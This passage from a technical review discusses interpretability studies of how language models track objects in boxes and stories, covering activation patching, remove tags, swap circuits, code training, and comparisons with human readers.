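| Second "put" | photo, into Box 1 | pin, into Box 3 |
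| Contents of Box 1 | apple, photo | orange, pear |

The researchers copied activations at the final word from the second text into the first. When they copied activations in the middle layers, CodeLlama tended to answer "jade" or "map", the objects in the same positions in the first text as the orange and the pear in the second. In later layers, the copied activations encoded the objects themselves, and the answer moved toward "orange" or "pear". The same small part of the activations encoded the positions of both the opening object and the added one.

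Models also find facts by their order in the text when the facts aren't about boxes. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) tested models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on facts about named people. The order in which a text mentioned the facts explained 66%, 29% and 49% of the variation in activations that depended on the question, while the identity of the person in the question explained none of it.

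Tang and colleagues traced circuits only in cases where the model's first word was right, so the circuits explain how a model finds one correct object, but not how it puts together the complete set. On questions with one added object, CodeLlama's first word was right 91% of the time, but its whole answer was right only 19% of the time. It often named the objects from the opening or those from the "put" sentence, but rarely both. Gemma-2-2B gave a completely correct answer 1% of the time.

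### Swapping the contents of two boxes

Swaps are a better test of whether a model keeps a record, because a sentence describing a swap doesn't name the objects that move. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies swaps in four instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion weights. In the paper's example, Box R holds the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy. After Boxes R and S swap contents, the model is asked what is in Box R, and the correct answer is the sock.

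The last-mention rule would give "rabbit". A model could get the right answer by updating both boxes' contents as soon as it reaches the swap. Or it could leave the original links unchanged and, when the question names Box R, look up Box S's initial contents instead.

The evidence favors the second method. In Gemma-2-9B, information about the sock went directly from its place in the opening to the answer, while information about the two boxes went through words that come after the swap. If the model had rewritten the boxes' contents, information about the sock should have reached the answer through an updated representation of Box R.

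Oh and Demberg then ran two tests on one group of heads. In each, they ran the model on a second text and copied the heads' attention patterns, which determine which tokens each head draws on, into the run on the original. In one test, the second text differed only in its objects, and the score for "egg", one of the new objects, rose by only 0.26. In the other, the second text listed Box S before Box R, so after the swap Box R held the first object in that text. The score for "rabbit", the first object in the original text, rose by 6.79. These heads therefore carry information about where to find an object, not its name.

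A model can thus handle a change that names no objects without keeping a record of the boxes. However, only one swap affected the answer to each question. Oh and Demberg got consistent results with more boxes and with an additional, irrelevant swap, but a chain of relevant swaps would require several redirections in the right order. Failures on long sequences in other tests suggest that following such a chain is much harder.

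### Removing an object

"Remove" is harder to trace than "put" because the right answer omits the removed object. Tang and colleagues started with logits, the scores from which a model computes the probability of each token. They compared an object's logit with and without a sentence that removes the object. That sentence named either the queried box or another one.

Adding a statement that an object was removed from a box raised CodeLlama's scores for most objects in the text, possibly because it made clearer what kind of word should come next. The removed object's score rose much less, so it fell behind the others as a possible answer. This effect was strongest when the question was about the box the object was removed from, but it also occurred when the question was about a different box. The model therefore seems to suppress the object in general, not just as an answer about one box.

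The researchers then looked for an internal signal they call a remove tag. They trained 700 probes, one for each pair of a box and an object, to determine whether the object had never been in the box, was in it, or had left it. In early layers, the probes worked well at the object's name and somewhat better at the box number in the operation sentence.

The researchers then erased the tag by changing the activations so that the probe could no longer detect it. When they did this at the object's name, CodeLlama started naming the removed object again. Erasing the tag at the box number didn't have this effect, even with several variations of the method, although the probe was more accurate there. The model therefore uses a signal tied to the object, regardless of which box the sentence names, and doesn't seem to use the information about the removal at the box number.

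This works on the original dataset because each object exists in only one place, and the generator never removes an object from a box that doesn't hold it. A removed object can't be a correct answer for any other box, so suppressing it everywhere causes no errors.

For "put", the useful signal is mainly at the box number. Erasing it there made the model leave out the new object while still naming the old ones. A "move" sentence seems to combine the two signals, with a remove tag on the object and a signal at the destination box that the object is now there. If the tag suppressed the object everywhere, the model should also leave it out of the destination box. The signal at the destination must be able to override the tag, but the study doesn't establish how.

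The signals may help explain why writing out the steps improves accuracy. The probes became less accurate at the box number for operations later in the text, but stayed about as accurate at the object's name. The information that ties a change to a particular box therefore fades over a long text, so Tang and colleagues expect step-by-step answers to help.

### Three cases missing from the original test

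If models use a global remove tag, they should fail when removing an object from one box doesn't mean it is gone from all of them. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such cases, and the table shows an example of each. In all three, a global tag would make the model leave out the removed object.

| Case | Opening | Operations | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | pill in Box 0, hat in Box 3 | remove the hat from Box 0 | Box 3 contains the hat |
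| Same object in two boxes | pill in Box 0, jar and pill in Box 3 | remove the pill from Box 0 | Box 3 contains the jar and the pill |
| Removed object put back | apple in Box 0, peach in Box 1 | remove the peach from Box 1, put the peach into Box 0 | Box 0 contains the apple and the peach |

They measured how often the model wrongly left the object out. For those failures, they erased the tag at the object's name in the removal sentence and checked whether the model now included the object. The repair rates are for whichever single layer worked best.

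| Case | Model | Object wrongly left out (%) | Failures repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | CodeLlama-13B | 84 | 66 |
| Removal from the wrong box | Llama-3.1-70B | 49 | 59 |
| Same object in two boxes | CodeLlama-13B | 56 | 73 |
| Same object in two boxes | Llama-3.1-70B | 27 | 74 |
| Removed object put back | CodeLlama-13B | 62 | 24 |
| Removed object put back | Llama-3.1-70B | 1 | 50 |

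The case with the same object in two boxes is the clearest evidence for a global tag. The text is unambiguous, the models often made the predicted mistake, and erasing the tag corrected about three quarters of the failures. For CodeLlama, this would reduce the failure rate from 56% to about 15%. The 70B model got most of these questions right with the tag intact, so it must partly use the box number in the removal sentence.

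Removing an object from the wrong box produced more failures, but it's less clear that these are mistakes. Someone who reads that the hat is in Box 3 and is then told to remove it from Box 0 might reasonably assume the writer meant Box 3. The same reading could explain why a model leaves the hat out of Box 3. Testing people on these texts would show how common this reading is.

CodeLlama's failures when the object is put back may have another cause. Even without a removal, the model seldom names both the original and the added objects in a box, so it would probably leave out the peach quite often anyway. The low repair rate of 24% fits this explanation. Tang and colleagues suggest instead that the model also has to put the two operations in the right order, and erasing a tag can't help with that. Testing the same texts without the removal sentence would show how much the removal contributes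 to the failures. Llama's 50% repair rate is not meaningful because the model failed on only about three of the 300 texts (1%).

The 70B Llama model's results resemble those of the last-mention rule. The rule fails when an object is removed from the wrong box or the same object is mentioned in two boxes, because the removal is the last mention in both cases. It works when the object is put back, because the "put" sentence is then the last mention, and the model made hardly any mistakes in those cases. Later sentences seem to override earlier ones in the model's answers, but it often ignores which box a removal refers to.

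Erasing the tag tests the explanation but wouldn't work as a general repair, because the researchers chose the removal sentence knowing that the object should remain in the answer. If the same object is in two boxes, erasing the tag would probably also make the model say, wrongly, that the pill is still in Box 0.

### What is missing for the question about code

Kim and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B is much better at the boxes task than Llama 2 13B. The probes detected no usable record of all the boxes in this same released model, so its advantage probably doesn't come from keeping one.

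However, Kim and colleagues gave the models two demonstrations, while Tang and colleagues mostly used none, and demonstrations can change how a model does the task. For example, when an object was removed from another box, CodeLlama suppressed that object more strongly if the box was close to the queried one in the text, but this pattern almost disappeared with two demonstrations. CodeLlama was also so inaccurate without demonstrations that the method it used may not be the one behind its better scores.

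Tang and colleagues compared the effect of removals on scores in more models, including Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. They describe these as pretrained without code, although Llama 2's training data included some. Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B showed the same general suppression of removed objects' scores as CodeLlama, but Llama 2 7B did not show it clearly. Global removal therefore doesn't seem to require heavy training on code, and CodeLlama's failures on the new cases show that such training doesn't prevent it.

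The study has no location probes, circuits or new removal cases for Llama 2 13B, so it can't show which part of the process code training improves. No published study seems to make this comparison for any of the released pairs. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) shows that a transformer trained on simple programs can learn to follow chains of assignments and ignore irrelevant ones. But it tests the model on the same kind of programs, so it doesn't show whether the skill carries over to English.

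Researchers could also compare Llama 2 13B and Code Llama 13B with the method that Prakash and colleagues used on models fine-tuned on arithmetic. They would run both models on a text with one operation, then replace the outputs of one group of heads in Llama 2 with those from Code Llama. If replacing the outputs of the heads that link objects to boxes raised Llama 2's accuracy, code training would have improved those links. If it made no difference, the improvement would have to come from elsewhere, such as the later steps that collect the objects for the answer.

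An easier test would be to run all five released pairs on the three new removal cases. It would require only the models' answers and would show whether models with more code training are better at using the box number in a removal.

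## Tests on short stories and comparison with people

Drożdż and Heilbron used short stories to test whether entity tracking requires a large model trained on a lot of code. If it does, small general models should fail on any text that reports changes, not just on lists of instructions about boxes. The researchers concluded that a model with 410 million weights already tracks entities as well as people do, which makes their study the main challenge to the earlier findings about size and code.

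The researchers generated the stories from templates, so the exact texts shouldn't appear in any model's training data. In each story, someone tidies a room and puts things into a box, a bag, a basket or a drawer. There are 12 possible objects, such as a key or a scarf, and five levels of complexity.

| Level | What happens | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one object goes into one place | people and models |
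| 2 | one object moves between two places | people and models |
| 3 | two objects move among three places | people and models |
| 4 | three objects and three places, with interleaved moves | people and models |
| 5 | four objects and four places | models only |

In one level-3 story, Dora puts a watch into a small bag, where she notices a wallet. She moves the watch from the bag to the basket, where it stays while she moves the wallet from the bag to the box and then pauses to check her phone.

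The study uses two measures of whether a reader knows this. For the explicit measure, the reader completes a sentence such as "The watch is in the ..." The implicit measure offers two continuations, one in which Dora later picks up the watch from the basket and places it into the bag, and one in which she picks it up from the bag and places it into the box. People choose between two answers, while a model counts as right if it gives the correct continuation the higher probability.

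In both measures, the question is where an object is, so one word is a complete answer. The boxes task requires a model to name every object in a box and nothing else.

The implicit measure is there because a small model may have the information it needs and still fail to produce the answer. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding tests of the same abilities, including analogies and grammar. The more demanding tests lowered scores most for models that were smaller or had less training.

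### How well people did

Drożdż and Heilbron recruited 48 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each person read 36 test stories, half for each measure, and 10 others with questions about different details, to discourage them from just looking for the objects. They had 40 seconds to read each story and then 15 seconds to read and answer the question.

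| Measure | Level 1 (%) | Level 4 (%) | All levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 87.2 | 65.0 | 75.3 |
| Implicit | 89.0 | 76.0 | 79.3 |

Each additional level reduced the odds of a right answer by about 32%. People did not do significantly better on objects that came later in the story, so the decline doesn't seem to come from forgetting the earlier sentences.

Drożdż and Heilbron also say that story length isn't the cause, but their design doesn't show this. The printed level-4 stories are more than twice as long as the level-1 stories, and asking about a different object doesn't change the length. Adding irrelevant sentences to the level-1 stories would test whether length matters.

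Many of people's errors probably have little to do with tracking. A level-1 story mentions one object and one place in about 23 words, yet people got 11% of these questions wrong on the implicit measure. A guess between two answers is right half the time, so an 11% error rate implies that people guessed on about 22% of the questions, perhaps because they weren't paying attention. The researchers had already excluded everyone who scored below 50%, which removed seven people from the explicit results and five from the implicit ones.

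"Human-level" accuracy in this study means the accuracy of paid participants who read quickly and apparently answered from memory. People who could take their time and reread the story would surely do better.

### How well models did

The study covers two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. On the implicit measure, Pythia's accuracy rose steadily from 53.5% at 70 million weights to 89.6% at 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron report that it reached the human level at 410 million. Their claim that all the base models showed substantial entity tracking is too strong for the smallest one, because guessing could easily produce 53.5% on 550 questions.

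OLMo 2 did better for its size. Its 1B base model scored 88.5%, almost as high as Pythia 12B. Larger OLMo 2 models generally scored higher, but the 32B base model scored lower than the 13B one. Drożdż and Heilbron treated the 32B model as an outlier, left it out of their statistical test, and suggested that changes to its training may explain the lower score.

Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, describe one relevant difference in architecture. The attention heads of the 32B model share part of their computation in groups of five, while those of the 7B and 13B models don't. Nobody has shown that this makes a model worse at tracking. The instruction-tuned 32B model had by far the highest explicit score of the OLMo 2 models, 93.5% compared with 65.6% for the tuned 13B model. The low implicit score of the 32B base model may therefore reflect a problem with the measure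 for this model rather than poor tracking.

Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2's explicit scores by up to 52.4 percentage points but did not improve its implicit scores. The 1B model's implicit score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that tuning helps models express what they can already track. Llama 2 7B's higher score on the boxes task after alignment tuning is consistent with this.

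Two much larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, got nearly everything right on both measures at every level.

The models weren't relying on knowledge of where things usually go. Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with made-up words such as "pothlard" and with things that don't belong in the scene, such as a volcano or silence. Accuracy stayed within 3 points of the original, even though the models gave the stories with made-up words probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower. But the last-mention rule works just as well with the replaced objects, so these controls can't show whether the models did more than apply it.

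### What a right answer requires

The appendix prints 22 examples, one for each measure in each of the 11 combinations of level and object. The last-mention rule answers all of them correctly. In Dora's story, for instance, the last sentence that mentions the watch moves it to the basket. The object in each question moves at most once after the text first gives its location, and in three of the 11 combinations it doesn't move at all.

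The text always states where the object ended up, so the stories don't test whether a reader can infer an unstated change, such as a box being empty after someone removes the only object in it, a key.

The implicit measure is even easier, because the wrong continuation is often implausible for reasons unrelated to the order of events. The table sorts the 11 printed implicit examples by where the wrong continuation takes the object from.

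| Place in the wrong continuation | Examples |
|---|---|
| The story never mentions it | 3 |
| The story mentions it, but the object was never there | 6 |
| The object was there earlier | 2 |

Only the last two examples, including Dora's story, require knowing that a moved object is no longer in its earlier place. A reader who remembered which places the text had linked to each object, but not the order, would get the other nine right and could guess on these two. That reader's expected score is 10 out of 11, or 91%.

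Eleven examples are a small sample, but the wrong place seems to be chosen at random from the three places where the object isn't. If so, the expected score over all 11 combinations is about 88%, well above the human average of 79.3% and close to Pythia 12B's 89.6%. A model can therefore reach the human level on this measure by linking objects to places, without applying any changes.

The two continuations also differ in where the object goes next (the bag or the box, in Dora's case), which affects their probabilities regardless of where the object is now. A better version of the test would use the same destination in both continuations and always offer the object's earlier place as the wrong answer.

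The explicit measure provides better evidence because it doesn't supply a wrong answer that is easy to reject. The same reader would guess between two places in eight of the 11 combinations and score about 64%. The tuned OLMo 2 13B model scored only slightly higher, at 65.6%, but the 32B model's 93.5% shows that it was using the order of events. However, Pythia scored at or below chance on the explicit measure, so the evidence for entity tracking in models with fewer than a billion weights comes entirely from the implicit measure.

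These scores also can't be compared with scores on the boxes task. Guessing gives 50% on the implicit measure, while the random baseline for non-trivial boxes questions was 14.1% in the tests by Kim and colleagues. If Pythia 12B's answers were always correct except when it guessed, its score of 89.6% would mean that about 79% of its answers were not guesses.

Hu and Frank distinguish between the difficulty of a task and the incidental demands it makes. Using larger numbers makes an arithmetic problem more difficult, while turning it into a word problem changes its incidental demands. The stories are easier than the boxes task because they have fewer objects and moves, and they make different incidental demands because they use ordinary prose and a simpler question. Any of these differences could explain the high scores, so the scores don't show that the format of the boxes task held small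 models back.

Giving Pythia 410M the original boxes texts with a two-way question about one object would help separate these effects. The closest existing results are from the BabyLM competition, which scores a version of the boxes task by likelihood. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) lists 19.1% for the competition's GPT-2 baseline, which has 124 million weights. But this part of the competition limits training text to about 10 million words, while Pythia trained on 300 billion tokens, so the low score may only reflect a lack of training.

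Likelihood scores also need a check for biased answer options, because such bias gave untrained models a misleading 42% on BabyLM's boxes questions. *Augustinian BabyLM* includes this check for a new test of what objects look like, and untrained models scored 49% to 51%, which is near chance. Drożdż and Heilbron report no results for untrained models, but Pythia 70M also scored near chance, which suggests that any such bias in the stories is small.

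### Code in the training data

Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that both model families had code in their training data, so their study can't show whether a model needs training on code to track entities in stories.

Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) report in *The Pile* that code from GitHub makes up 7.59% of the data by bytes, and Stack Exchange, which covers programming among many other subjects, makes up another 5.13%. If the share in tokens is similar, Pythia saw about 23 billion tokens of GitHub code. For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues list 83 billion tokens of code in a pretraining mix of 3.9 trillion, or about 2%, and another 11.8 billion tokens of mathematical proofs written as code.

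These amounts are small compared with Code Llama 13B's 500 billion tokens of additional training, so a model can do well on this easier test with far less code. But 23 billion tokens may still be enough to affect performance. In the pretraining experiments by Aryabumi and colleagues, 8 billion tokens of code late in training were associated with better scores on reasoning in English.

Running the story test on the models that Petty and colleagues trained on controlled mixtures would show whether code makes a difference, provided the wrong answers were made harder to reject. These models have 374 million weights, close to the size at which Pythia reportedly reaches the human level, and some of them had no code added to their training text.

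### Whether the boxes task asks too much

Drożdż and Heilbron object that the boxes task is more like a puzzle or a program than a story, because they think people would need step-by-step reasoning to do it and would struggle without extra time and pen and paper. Readers of a story, by contrast, update their picture of where things are as they read.

Kim and Schuster had anticipated part of this objection in 2023. They agreed that people couldn't be expected to remember the contents of seven boxes. But a transformer can look back at any word in its context window, the text it can process at once, so they argued that the right comparison is with a person who can reread the written text after hearing the question. They could easily do the task this way themselves, but they didn't formally test other people.

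This answers the point about memory well. In the earlier example, a reader with the text in hand needs only the opening description and the two sentences that mention Box 6 to work out what is in it, and would hardly need pen and paper. Listing the contents of all seven boxes after 12 operations would be more work. The same argument weakens the claim that large models outperform people on the stories, because the models could look back at the text and the people apparently could not.

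Rereading doesn't make a list of instructions more like a story, though, so the point about format remains. Kim and Schuster would have to answer it with their view that entity tracking should be largely independent of how a text is worded. By that standard, it shouldn't matter whether a text is about beakers or recipes. A model that can follow Dora's watch but not the contents of Box 6 would have an ability that works only in some kinds of text, and the boxes task would be a fair way to show this.

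If additional code training improves entity tracking in general, Code Llama 13B should also beat Llama 2 13B on stories. If it only improves performance on program-like texts, the advantage should shrink or disappear on stories. The existing stories are probably too easy to show a difference, since much smaller models already score close to 90% on the implicit measure. A useful comparison would need stories in which objects move several times, including some in which a character empties one container into another without the text naming its contents.
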